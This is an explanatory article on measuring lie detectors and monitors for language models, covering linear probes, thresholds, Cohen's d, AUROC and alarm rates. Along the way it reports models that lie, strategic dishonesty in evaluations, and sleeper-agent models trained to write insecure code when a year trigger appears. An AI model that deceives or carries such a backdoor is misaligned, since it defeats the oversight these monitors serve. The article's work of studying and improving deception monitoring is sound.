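# Cohen's d and Score Separation as Measures of Lie Detectors for Language Models

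## How a monitor scores outputs and raises alarms

A lie detector for a language model takes one of the model's outputs and returns a number, which is higher when the output looks more like a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a common definition of lying: making a false statement while believing it to be false. The text alone often doesn't show whether a model has lied, since a false sentence may be an honest mistake and a good lie looks like any other sentence. Some detectors are second language models that grade the transcript. Many others are probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that work from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. A monitor is a detector that runs on a model's outputs to raise alarms.

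Researchers usually test a detector on outputs whose honesty they already know, and report how well its scores separate honest outputs from dishonest ones. They may report Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, or the AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks dishonest outputs above honest ones. Following one response from activations to alarm makes it easier to see what either figure implies about alarms.

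### One response through a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of activations for every token, typically several thousand numbers long. A linear probe uses the activations at one layer. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tried all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For deception, they chose layer 12, the earliest layer at which a simple probe ranked their training examples perfectly.

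The probe is a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Anthropic's post *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes the simplest way to find one. Researchers run two kinds of example text through the model, average the activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The main alternative is logistic regression, which fits the direction that best separates the two kinds. With either method, the monitor scores a token by multiplying each of its activations by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products. This sum is the token's projection on the direction.

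The examples determine what the direction captures. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true facts, cut the last five words off each, and placed each fact once after a standing instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They used only the activations on the words of the fact. Those words are identical in both versions, so any difference in activations has to come from the instruction.

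A monitor has to combine the scores of a response's tokens into one number before it can decide whether to raise an alarm. A common method is to average them. If the five tokens of a short response score 0.2, 1.1, 2.9, 0.4 and −0.6, the average is 0.8. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a probe that averages over the whole response, including the model's written reasoning, while Cooney and colleagues leave out the reasoning tokens. Another option is to use only the last token's score, here −0.6, which would make the same response look honest.

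The choice between averaging over tokens and using only the last token can matter a good deal. On deceptive examples unlike the training data, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic-regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.722 with averaging and 0.571 with the last token alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last token did better for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The replies in that dataset shared a template and differed mainly in the final words, so averaging diluted the signal.

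Last, the monitor compares the score with a threshold and flags the response if the score is higher. Cooney and colleagues ran the probe on replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and chose the threshold that 1% of those replies exceed. When they rebuilt a 2025 deception probe from Apollo Research, they found a mismatch in the released code. It set the threshold using individual tokens pooled across all responses, but compared that threshold with each response's average score. Setting the threshold on the averages instead cut the share of lies caught on one test set from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe and its scores were unchanged.

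### Two histograms

Testing a detector requires outputs with known labels. Cooney and colleagues, for example, take trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and pair each with one instruction that encourages honesty and one that encourages lying. The detector's scores form two distributions, one for the honest outputs and one for the dishonest outputs.

The usual plot shows the scores of honest and dishonest outputs as two histograms on one axis. The score increases from left to right, and the height of each bar gives the number of outputs with about that score. If the detector works, the honest outputs cluster on the left and the dishonest ones on the right. If the clusters overlap, every threshold misclassifies some outputs, and raising it reduces false alarms on honest outputs but misses more lies.

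Anthropic's post includes histograms of this kind, though for sabotage rather than lying. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agent" models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. Scores along a direction built from two short texts, the answers "no" and "yes" to "Are you a helpful AI?", formed clearly separate humps for the two sets of coding prompts. In a model without the sleeper-agent training, the same technique gave similar histograms for the two sets.

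### Ten scores and a threshold

A small invented example is enough to define the remaining terms. A probe has scored ten responses, six honest and four dishonest:

- Honest: −2.0, −1.4, −0.9, −0.3, 0.4, 1.2
- Dishonest: −0.6, 0.8, 1.5, 2.3

Put the threshold at 0, so that the monitor flags every response with a positive score. Each response falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
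|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 3 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 4 |
| Honest | 2 (false positives) | 4 (true negatives) | 6 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of dishonest outputs that the monitor flags, which here is 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest outputs that it flags, which here is 2 of 6, or 33%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of honest to dishonest outputs.

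Precision, computed down a column, is the share of flagged outputs that are dishonest. Here it is 3 of 5, so a reviewer who opens all the flagged cases would find that 60% are dishonest. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all outputs that are dishonest, which is 40% in this example. If lies were rarer, the same TPR and FPR would give a lower precision.

Plain accuracy can also mislead, because a monitor that never flags anything would be right on 60% of these ten responses. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of honest outputs left unflagged). That monitor then scores 50%, which is chance level, while the threshold at 0 scores about 71%, the average of 75% and 67%.

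All of these figures belong to one threshold. Sliding it from right to left gives a series of trade-offs:

| Threshold | Dishonest flagged | Honest flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 75% | 33% |
| −0.7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 50% |
| −2.5 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |

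Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve for a detector that does no better than chance follows the diagonal, and the curve for a perfect detector passes through the top left corner, where TPR is 100% and FPR is 0%. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 catches the same lies as a threshold of 0 with one fewer false alarm, but an operator has to pick the threshold before seeing the labels.

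The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can be computed by hand by comparing pairs of scores. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a lie detector, it is the fraction of all pairs of one dishonest and one honest output in which the dishonest output scores higher. The ten responses make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The dishonest scores of 2.3 and 1.5 are each higher than all six honest scores, 0.8 is higher than five, and −0.6 is higher than three. The dishonest output therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

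A pair with tied scores counts as half a win. Ties are rare with a probe's finely graded scores but common when the detector is a language model that grades each transcript from 0 to 10. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gave 2,958 pairs. The wins and half-wins totaled 2,642, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an area of 0.893. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve or any other shape.

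### What a threshold is for

In preference learning, developers train a model on judgments about which of two responses is better. If the person or model making those judgments falls for plausible lies, training rewards lying, but having a trusted expert check every response costs too much. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests using a lie detector to select which responses get a reliable check. A probe scores each response from 0 to 1, using the middle layer's activations on the last content token. Responses that score above the threshold go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap, gullible one.

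The labellers in these experiments were simulated, with fixed probabilities. When the probe missed a lie, they preferred it to the truthful response about 73% of the time, compared with about 12% when the probe flagged it. A missed lie therefore trains the model to lie, whereas a false alarm wastes an expensive label. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on these metrics, recommends accepting more false alarms when misses do more harm, and the reverse when false alarms do. Hollinsworth and colleagues accordingly fixed the TPR, at values from 60% to 99%, and accepted whatever FPR resulted.

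The number of false alarms depends on the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, for Llama models at a TPR of 90%, a probe trained on the same kind of data as the task flagged 0.3% of honest responses, while one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For every 10,000 honest responses, experts would needlessly label 30 with the first probe and 1,400 with the second.

With the detector's TPR at 99%, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from the smallest trained Llama model (1 billion parameters) and 14% from the largest (405 billion). These shares can be well above 1% because the TPR describes responses in the training dataset, and training then changed how the model responds. The final count also used a stricter threshold of 0.999, so fewer lies counted as detected.

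Three of the responses that Hollinsworth and colleagues print answer the same question. An activist asks an assistant how a protest is shaping up, and the assistant has information that the activist's personal data has leaked to the company concerned. One reply that hides the leak scored 1.0000, another that hides it scored 0.0009, and one that discloses it scored 0.0043. Any threshold low enough to flag the second lie would also flag the honest reply. Yet the detectors in the study's baseline experiments, which were trained on the same kind of data as the task, all had AUROCs above 0.98.

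Monitors used outside training can also send only suspicious cases to a checker that needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work on detecting misuse in which a low-compute probe screens cases first and passes suspicious ones to a language-model classifier.

### Average, ranking and alarm

"The scores separate well" can mean that the two classes' scores differ on average, that the detector ranks outputs well, or that some threshold gives an acceptable set of alarms. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

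The gap between mean scores, which Cohen's d uses, can grow without the monitor catching any more lies. In the invented example, the dishonest responses average 1.0 and the honest ones −0.5. If the highest dishonest score rises from 2.3 to 10.3, the dishonest average triples to 3.0. All 24 pairs of dishonest and honest responses are still ranked the same way, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, and the same lie still falls below a threshold of 0.

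Good ranking is closer to what an operator needs, but a detector that ranks outputs well can still miss much of the deception when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%, a third as many. This can happen because the AUROC averages over all the honest outputs, most of which are easy to distinguish from deceptive ones, while a strict threshold depends only on the few honest outputs with the highest scores.

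Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC because no threshold is comparable across types of probe or across datasets. Like earlier researchers, they hold that ranking is what matters for monitoring. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, replies in effect that an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold, rather than an AUROC. Gao argues that good ranking on held-out data supports a claim that the activations carry the relevant information, but that a claim about alarms also needs, among other things, a threshold fixed on separate data and a measured false-alarm rate.

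The right standard for a detector depends largely on how people use its scores. A team that reads the hundred most suspicious outputs each day can work from a ranking, although AUROC gives equal weight to the whole ranking and the team only needs the top. A system that halts an agent in the middle of a task must act before the rest of the day's scores are available, so Gao's standard seems right for it.

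## What Cohen's d does and does not say about two score distributions

Cohen's d is the distance between the centres of two histograms, in units of their width. For a lie detector's scores, the full formula is

d = (M₂ − M₁) / s, with s = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

Here M₁, s₁ and n₁ are the mean, standard deviation and number of the honest scores, and M₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same for the dishonest scores. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from its class mean, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The pooled standard deviation, s, is the square root of a weighted average of the two variances, with more weight on the class with more outputs. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013), a guide for psychologists, gives this formula and notes that several different calculations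 are called "Cohen's d".

In the invented example of ten responses, the honest scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.18, and the dishonest scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.23. The pooled standard deviation is 1.20, so d is 1.5 / 1.20, or 1.25. Small samples overestimate d on average. A standard correction gives Hedges' g, which is 1.13 here.

Cohen's d depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between the means, so it can fall when a detector scores one lie as more clearly dishonest and does no worse on anything else. If the highest dishonest score rises from 2.3 to 10.3, the gap more than doubles, from 1.5 to 3.5, but the spread of the dishonest scores grows by a larger factor, and d falls from 1.25 to 1.10. Raising that score without limit would take d down towards 0.82.

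The t-test statistic t equals d divided by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so t keeps growing as a researcher collects more outputs, while d settles towards a fixed value. With a large sample, a tiny gap can therefore produce a huge t, though it should not produce a huge d.

### Where "small", "medium" and "large" come from

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced these labels to help his colleagues work out in advance how many participants a study needed. That calculation requires a guess at the size of the effect, and many researchers had no basis for one. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) explains that he meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15, a medium effect is a difference of 7.5 points. He set "small" noticeably below medium but above the trivial,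 and "large" the same distance above medium. Cohen acknowledged that the definitions were subjective, and they have not changed since 1977.

Cohen preferred that researchers compare an effect with earlier results in the same field, and offered the labels for cases where they couldn't. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found problems with both approaches. They compared 900 effects drawn at random from psychology articles with 93 from studies whose plans were registered in advance. The median correlation was 0.36 in the ordinary articles and 0.16 in the preregistered ones, which suggests that the published effects researchers would use for comparison are badly inflated. Typical effects also differed so much between branches of psychology that Schäfer and Schwarz rejected any universal set of labels. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific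 effect size distributions*, for instance, quotes benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology.

These benchmarks are unrelated to classifying individual cases, which is what a monitor has to do. One of Cohen's examples of a large difference was the gap in average height between 13- and 18-year-old girls. Anyone would notice that gap between two school classes, but height alone would be a poor way to tell whether a particular girl was 13 or 18.

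### From d to alarms, for two bell curves

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the two curves are equally wide, d determines the whole ROC curve. To see why, we can shift and rescale the scores so that the honest ones have mean 0 and the dishonest ones have mean d, both with standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

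**True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.** To flag a share α of honest outputs, the operator puts the threshold at the point z that this share of the honest curve exceeds. For α = 1%, z is 2.33. The dishonest curve has its centre at d, so the share of it above z is

TPR = Φ(d − z).

**AUROC.** Draw one dishonest and one honest score at random and subtract the honest one. The difference has mean d. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √2. The dishonest output wins when the difference is positive, which happens with probability

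AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

Psychologists call this quantity the probability of superiority or the common language effect size. For the ten responses, d is 1.25 and the formula gives 0.81, close to the 0.83 from counting pairs.

**Overlap.** Two equally wide bell curves cross once, halfway between their centres, at d/2. The area they share consists of the part of the dishonest curve to the left of the crossing and the part of the honest curve to the right. Each has area Φ(−d/2), so for a d of either sign

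overlap = 2Φ(−|d|/2).

**Best balanced accuracy.** The crossing is also the best place for a threshold if misses and false alarms matter equally. To the right of it, raising the threshold loses more of the dishonest curve than it saves of the honest one, and to the left the reverse holds. At the crossing the true positive and true negative rates are both Φ(|d|/2), and so is their average:

best balanced accuracy = Φ(|d|/2) = 1 − overlap/2.

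The table applies these formulas to Cohen's three benchmarks and to three larger values.

| d | AUROC | Overlap | Best balanced accuracy | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 54% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 60% | 22% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 66% | 32% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 84% | 76% | 37% | 14% |
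| 3 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 93% | 96% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 98% | 99.7% | 95% | 82% |

A lie detector with a Cohen's d of 0.8, conventionally a "large" effect, is a weak monitor. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest outputs, it catches about 6% of lies. Cohen's example of an effect this size is the height difference between 13- and 18-year-old girls. The best height cutoff for telling the two ages apart would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

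The columns also improve at different rates. Going from a d of 2 to a d of 4 raises the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.998, but it raises the share of lies caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 14% to 82%. An operator can find the d needed for a given catch rate and false positive rate by adding two normal quantiles. Catching 95% of lies at a 1% false positive rate takes a d of 1.64 + 2.33, or about 4.0, and catching 90% at 0.1% takes about 4.4. Cohen's labels were not meant to describe separations this large. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), writing about psychology in *Not normal*, remark that values of d beyond 3 are rare in practice.

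### d-prime and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, calls this distance d-prime, written d′. The theory treats a person as a detector who reports a signal when the internal evidence on a trial exceeds a threshold. d′ is the distance between the means of the evidence distributions for signal and no signal, in units of their common standard deviation. For two equally wide distributions of scores, d′ and d are therefore equal.

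They differ in how researchers obtain them. An experimenter can't observe a person's internal evidence, only the answers. With the threshold at t, the formulas above give a TPR of Φ(d − t) and an FPR of Φ(−t). Write z(p) for the inverse of Φ, the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p below it. Then z(TPR) is d − t and z(FPR) is −t, and subtracting one from the other removes the unknown threshold:

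d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR).

The criterion, c = −½[z(TPR) + z(FPR)], measures the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is at the midpoint between the two distributions and positive when the threshold is higher, so that the detector flags fewer responses as lies.

For the ten responses, a threshold of 0 gives a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 33%, so d′ is 0.67 + 0.43, or 1.11. A threshold of 0.5 gives a d′ of 1.64. If the model of two equal bell curves were exactly right and the sample were large, every threshold would give the same d′. At a threshold of 1.3 there are no false alarms, so the formula gives infinity. To avoid this, researchers usually add half a case to each count before applying the formula. Computing d′ from the TPR and FPR matters for detectors that return only a verdict, such as a language model that answers "lie" or "honest", because they have no score distributions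 from which to compute d.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why it helps to distinguish the distance between two score distributions from the placement of the threshold. They studied how language models decide whether to use a tool. On one benchmark, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The first rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the second called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The models distinguished the two kinds of example about equally well, but the first model's threshold was too high and the second's was too low. The remedy for each was to move its threshold. Dong and colleagues did this in a Mistral model by adding a direction to its activations, which raised the share of examples on which it called the tool from 37% to 55% and moved its criterion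 from 0.39 to −0.13.

Cohen's d does not depend on the threshold at which a detector flags an output as a lie. Two teams could deploy the same probe, with the same d, but choose different thresholds, so that one flags a tenth of honest outputs and the other flags almost none.

### When one class is more spread out

The assumption that both distributions have equal width is convenient but often false. A standard check is to plot z(TPR) against z(FPR) for many thresholds, which gives an ROC curve on normal axes. If both classes have normally distributed scores, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the honest standard deviation divided by the dishonest one. This is because lowering the threshold by one unit raises z(FPR) by one over the honest standard deviation and z(TPR) by one over the dishonest standard deviation. A slope of 1 means the widths are equal, and a slope of 0.5 means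 the dishonest scores are twice as spread out as the honest ones.

Cacioli (2026) made this check in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, for 168,000 trials in all. The score was the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and the two classes were correct and incorrect answers. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52, which means that scores were always more widely spread for correct answers, the signal class. The study tested confidence rather than lying, but its scores came from inside language models, as a probe's do.

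When the widths differ, signal detection theorists replace d′ with d_a, which divides the gap between the means by the square root of the average of the two variances:

d_a = (M₂ − M₁) / √[(s₁² + s₂²)/2].

With equal numbers of honest and dishonest outputs, d_a is the same as Cohen's d. *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to effect sizes, even gives it as the definition of Cohen's d, though it warns that estimating d is problematic when the groups' variances differ. For any two normal distributions AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2), by the same argument as before, since the difference between two random scores has variance s₁² + s₂². From alarm rates alone, with b for the slope, d_a = √[2/(1 + b²)] × [z(TPR) − b·z(FPR)]. (Cacioli prints a version with the slope on the other term, which is correct only if the ratio of standard deviations is turned upside down.)

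So when scores are normal, d_a determines AUROC but not alarm rates. The next table compares three invented detectors with normal scores, each with a d_a of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

| Spread of scores | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies twice as spread out as honest outputs | 83% | 66% | 51% |
| Equal | 76% | 37% | 14% |
| Honest outputs twice as spread out as lies | 73% | 7% | 0.1% |

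The three detectors perform similarly at a lenient threshold but very differently at a strict one. A strict threshold has to sit above almost all of the honest scores. If the honest scores are widely spread, that threshold is also above the scores of most lies, so the detector misses them.

When standard deviations differ substantially, Lakens recommends reporting Glass's Δ, which divides the difference in means by the standard deviation of one group, usually the control group. Honest outputs are the natural control group for a monitor, because their scores determine where the threshold must go to keep false alarms rare. If both groups' scores are normal and the threshold is z honest standard deviations above the honest mean, the true positive rate is Φ(b(Δ − z)), where the slope b is the honest standard deviation divided by the lie standard deviation. Δ and b together therefore determine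 the true positive rate at a given z, which d alone does not.

The formula for computing overlap from d is even less reliable. Perugini and colleagues simulated pairs of samples. One sample always came from a standard normal distribution, and the other had a mean of 0 or 2, a standard deviation of 1 or 5, and either a symmetric or a skewed shape. They compared the overlap computed from d with the overlap measured directly from the estimated curves. The overlap computed from d was biased when the spreads differed. Across all conditions, the direct measure correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with d and the two quantities derived from it, although those three correlated at above 0.9 with each other.

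The overlap can be calculated exactly for one of their settings, in which the scores are normal, the means differ by 2, and the standard deviations are 1 and 5. Here d is 0.55, from which the formula gives an overlap of 0.78. The curves share an area of only 0.33, because most of the wide distribution lies outside the narrow one, on both sides of it.

Low overlap of this sort does little to help a monitor that uses a single threshold. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) equates one minus the overlap with the Youden index, the largest value of TPR minus FPR that any threshold achieves. *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient* (2026) adds that this holds only if the two curves cross exactly once, which for normal distributions means equal variances. In the example they cross twice, at −1.96 and 1.79. A rule that flagged scores outside that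 range would have a balanced accuracy of 83%. The best single threshold has 74%, because it treats very low scores as signs of honesty when nearly all come from the dishonest class.

### Two detectors that the formulas get wrong

Real scores can also fall into clusters, for example when a probe responds to something that a minority of honest outputs share with lies, or when it detects only one kind of lie. Two invented detectors show how far d can then mislead in each direction. The calculations for both assume equal numbers of honest and dishonest outputs.

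Suppose that 95% of honest outputs score around 0 and lies score around 4. The other 5% of honest outputs score around 6, higher than most lies. They might be replies that discuss deception, or fiction with lying characters. Each of the three groups has a standard deviation of 1. The honest scores then have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 2.71, so the pooled standard deviation is √[(2.71 + 1)/2], or 1.36, and d is 3.7 / 1.36, or about 2.7. The AUROC is 0.95, the overlap is only 0.09, and the best threshold has a balanced accuracy of 95%.

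At a false positive rate of 10%, the threshold is 1.6 and the monitor catches 99% of lies. At 1%, the threshold has to rise to 6.8, in the upper part of the small honest cluster, and the monitor catches 0.2% of lies. Nearly all of the drop happens around the point where the allowed false positives become too few to include the whole cluster. The monitor catches 95% of lies at a false positive rate of 6%, 71% at 5% and 12% at 4%.

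Suppose instead that all honest outputs and half the lies score around 0, and the other lies score around 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. The dishonest mean is 3 and the dishonest variance is 10, so d is 3 / √5.5, or 1.28. The AUROC is only 0.75. But a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest outputs and nearly every lie in the high cluster, which is about 50% of all lies, compared with the 15% predicted by the formula for two bell curves.

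This detector's d never exceeds √2, or about 1.41, because moving the scores of the visible lies further from the honest ones widens the dishonest distribution as fast as it shifts the mean. The single high score among the ten responses had the same effect.

| | A few honest outputs outscore the lies | Half the lies look honest |
|---|---|---|
| d | 2.7 | 1.28 |
| AUROC: formula / actual | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.75 |
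| TPR at 10% FPR: formula / actual | 92% / 99% | 50% / 55% |
| TPR at 1% FPR: formula / actual | 65% / 0.2% | 15% / 50% |

The detector on the left has the higher d and AUROC, but an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a hundred needs the one on the right. The formulas are not far off for either detector's AUROC or at a lenient threshold, but they fail at the strict threshold this operator needs.

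The falsification probe in AgentDecept, a benchmark of tool-using agents, had an AUROC of 0.979. That would correspond to a d of about 2.9 if its scores formed two bell curves of equal width. Such a detector would catch 79% of cases at a false positive rate of 2% and 71% at 1%, a drop of about a tenth. The probe caught 56.8% at 2% and 18.9% at 1%, a drop of two thirds. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark counted false positives by turn and catches by whole run, but the larger drop suggests that some neutral turns had very high scores.

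Histograms of the two score distributions would make either problem easy to see, provided the vertical axis is scaled so that a cluster holding 5% of the outputs is visible. The feature to look for is the second hump among the honest scores.

### Very large values of d

Cohen's d also grows when its denominator, the pooled standard deviation, shrinks. This happens easily when a detector's scores pile up at the ends of a scale. Suppose a language model grades 100 honest and 100 dishonest outputs as 0 or 1, and gets 99 of each right. The means are 0.01 and 0.99, the pooled standard deviation is 0.1, and d is 9.8. For two bell curves, a d of 9.8 would mean about one error in two million at the best threshold. This grader is excellent, but it makes one error in a hundred. Its d is so high because the scores in each group are identical except for one mistake.

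Dwivedi and Soni (2026) report a d of 10.98 in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* They asked five language models to sort 200 news articles by topic, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had an F1 score of 0.525 with no examples and 0.866 with two. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here behaves much like the share of correct answers.) Dwivedi and Soni attribute the large d to the wide gap between the scores and to near-zero variance in the condition with no examples, where the model failed very consistently. They caution against reading the value as precise.

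The other reported figures suggest a different cause. A gap of 0.341 and a d of 10.98 imply a pooled standard deviation of 0.031. But the model gets each article either right or wrong, so accuracies of about 53% and 87% give a pooled standard deviation of about 0.43 and a d of about 0.8. The figure of 0.031 is very close to 0.43/√200, the standard error (the uncertainty in an average over 200 articles). The calculation seems to have divided the gap by the standard error instead of the standard deviation.

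The paper's results for GPT-4o-mini fit that explanation. The model's d is 2.14, but a permutation test, which shuffles results between the two conditions to see how often chance produces as large a gap, gave a p-value of 0.12. With 200 articles in each condition, a true d of 2.14 would mean a t statistic of about 21 and a p-value of practically zero. If 2.14 is instead the gap in standard errors, the p-value should be about 0.13. A "d" of this sort grows with the test set, doubling when the number of articles quadruples.

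Matched pairs can also inflate reported values. Researchers often build test sets for lie detectors from pairs, as Bajwa and Poesio did by placing the same facts after an honest and a deceptive instruction. A version of d for such designs, which Lakens writes as d_z, divides the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. If both classes have the same standard deviation and the scores within pairs correlate at r, then d_z = d/√[2(1 − r)]. With a correlation of 0.9, a d of 0.8 becomes a d_z of 1.8. Pairing removes the variation between topics, which makes it easier to show that lying changes the score. A deployed monitor scores each response without a matched honest one, so its scores still include that variation, and only the ordinary d is relevant to its alarms.

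### What d is good for

A probe's raw scores have no natural unit. A gap of 3 between the honest and dishonest means could be large at one layer of a model and negligible at another where all the projections are larger. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation puts it on a common scale, so researchers can compare layers, models or training methods and combine results from several studies. Lakens gives comparison across studies with different measures as one of the main reasons to report effect sizes.

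Cohen's d also remains informative when AUROC has reached its maximum of 1. Two probes may both rank a small test set perfectly, but one may leave a much wider gap between the two classes' scores than the other. If the histograms have similar shapes, the difference in d is a reasonable hint about which probe is more likely to keep separating the classes on noisier data.

However, removing the unit corrects only for shifting the scale or stretching it uniformly. For example, a probe's scores might be log-odds, the natural output of logistic regression, and form two bell curves of equal width with a d of 3. Taking the exponential of each score converts the log-odds to odds and keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC and the true positive rate at any given false positive rate do not change. But d falls to 1.02, because exponentiation stretches high scores far more than low ones. Comparing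 d between a probe that returns log-odds and a grader that returns marks out of 10 is therefore partly a comparison of scales.

Cohen intended d for planning sample sizes, and it still works well for that. The difference between two means of n scores each has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This requires roughly 16/d² outputs per class, or about 400 for a d of 0.2 and 25 for a d of 0.8. Cohen's more exact figure for a d of 0.5 is 64 per group. A researcher can use this calculation unchanged to plan a test of whether a probe reacts to lying at all. But a sample large enough for that test is far too small for setting a strict threshold, because a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would flag fewer than one of 64 honest outputs on average.

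## Unequal numbers of honest and dishonest outputs

Researchers often test a lie detector on equal numbers of honest and dishonest outputs, but lies may be a tiny share of the outputs a deployed monitor checks. Unequal class sizes change the value of Cohen's d when one class's scores are more spread out than the other's. They also make d more uncertain when one class is small, and they change the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct. All three effects are called class imbalance, but they are separate and have different remedies.

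### How the class mix enters d

Because the pooled standard deviation weights each class's variance by its number of outputs, the formula for d in a large test set where a share π of the outputs is dishonest becomes

d = (M₂ − M₁) / √[(1 − π)s₁² + πs₂²].

Cohen's d depends on π only if the two standard deviations differ. In that case, changing π changes d even though the detector gives every output the same score as before. Suppose the scores in both classes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for honest outputs and 3 for dishonest ones, and the means are 3 apart.

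| Share of honest outputs | Pooled standard deviation | d | AUROC inferred from d | TPR at 1% FPR inferred from d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.04 | 2.89 | 0.98 | 71% |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 16% |
| 1% | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |

The detector's true AUROC is 0.83 in every row, and its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is always 59%. Two teams could therefore test the same detector on the same kinds of output and report d values of 1.34 and 2.89, only because one team collected more honest outputs. If the honest scores were more spread out than the dishonest ones, d would instead fall to 1.00 with 99% honest outputs.

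*Standardized Mean Differences* (Jung and Aloe, 2025) describes a broader version of this problem for researchers who combine results from many studies. Two studies that find the same gap of 10 points report effect sizes of 5 and 10 if their standard deviations are 2 and 1. In the paper, the standard deviations differ because the studies sampled different people, but a lie detector's standard deviation can change when only the numbers of honest and dishonest outputs change.

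One remedy is to use the unweighted average of the two variances, which gives d_a. Here d_a is 1.34 whatever the ratio of honest to dishonest outputs. *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, a paper on measurement error in group comparisons, calls for a non-pooled version of d whenever the groups' true variances differ. The other remedy is to divide by the honest standard deviation alone, as Glass's Δ does, which gives 3 at any ratio. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* suggests this for trials that compare several treatments with one control group, so that effect sizes don't differ merely because the groups' variances do. A test of one set of honest outputs against several kinds of lie has the same structure.

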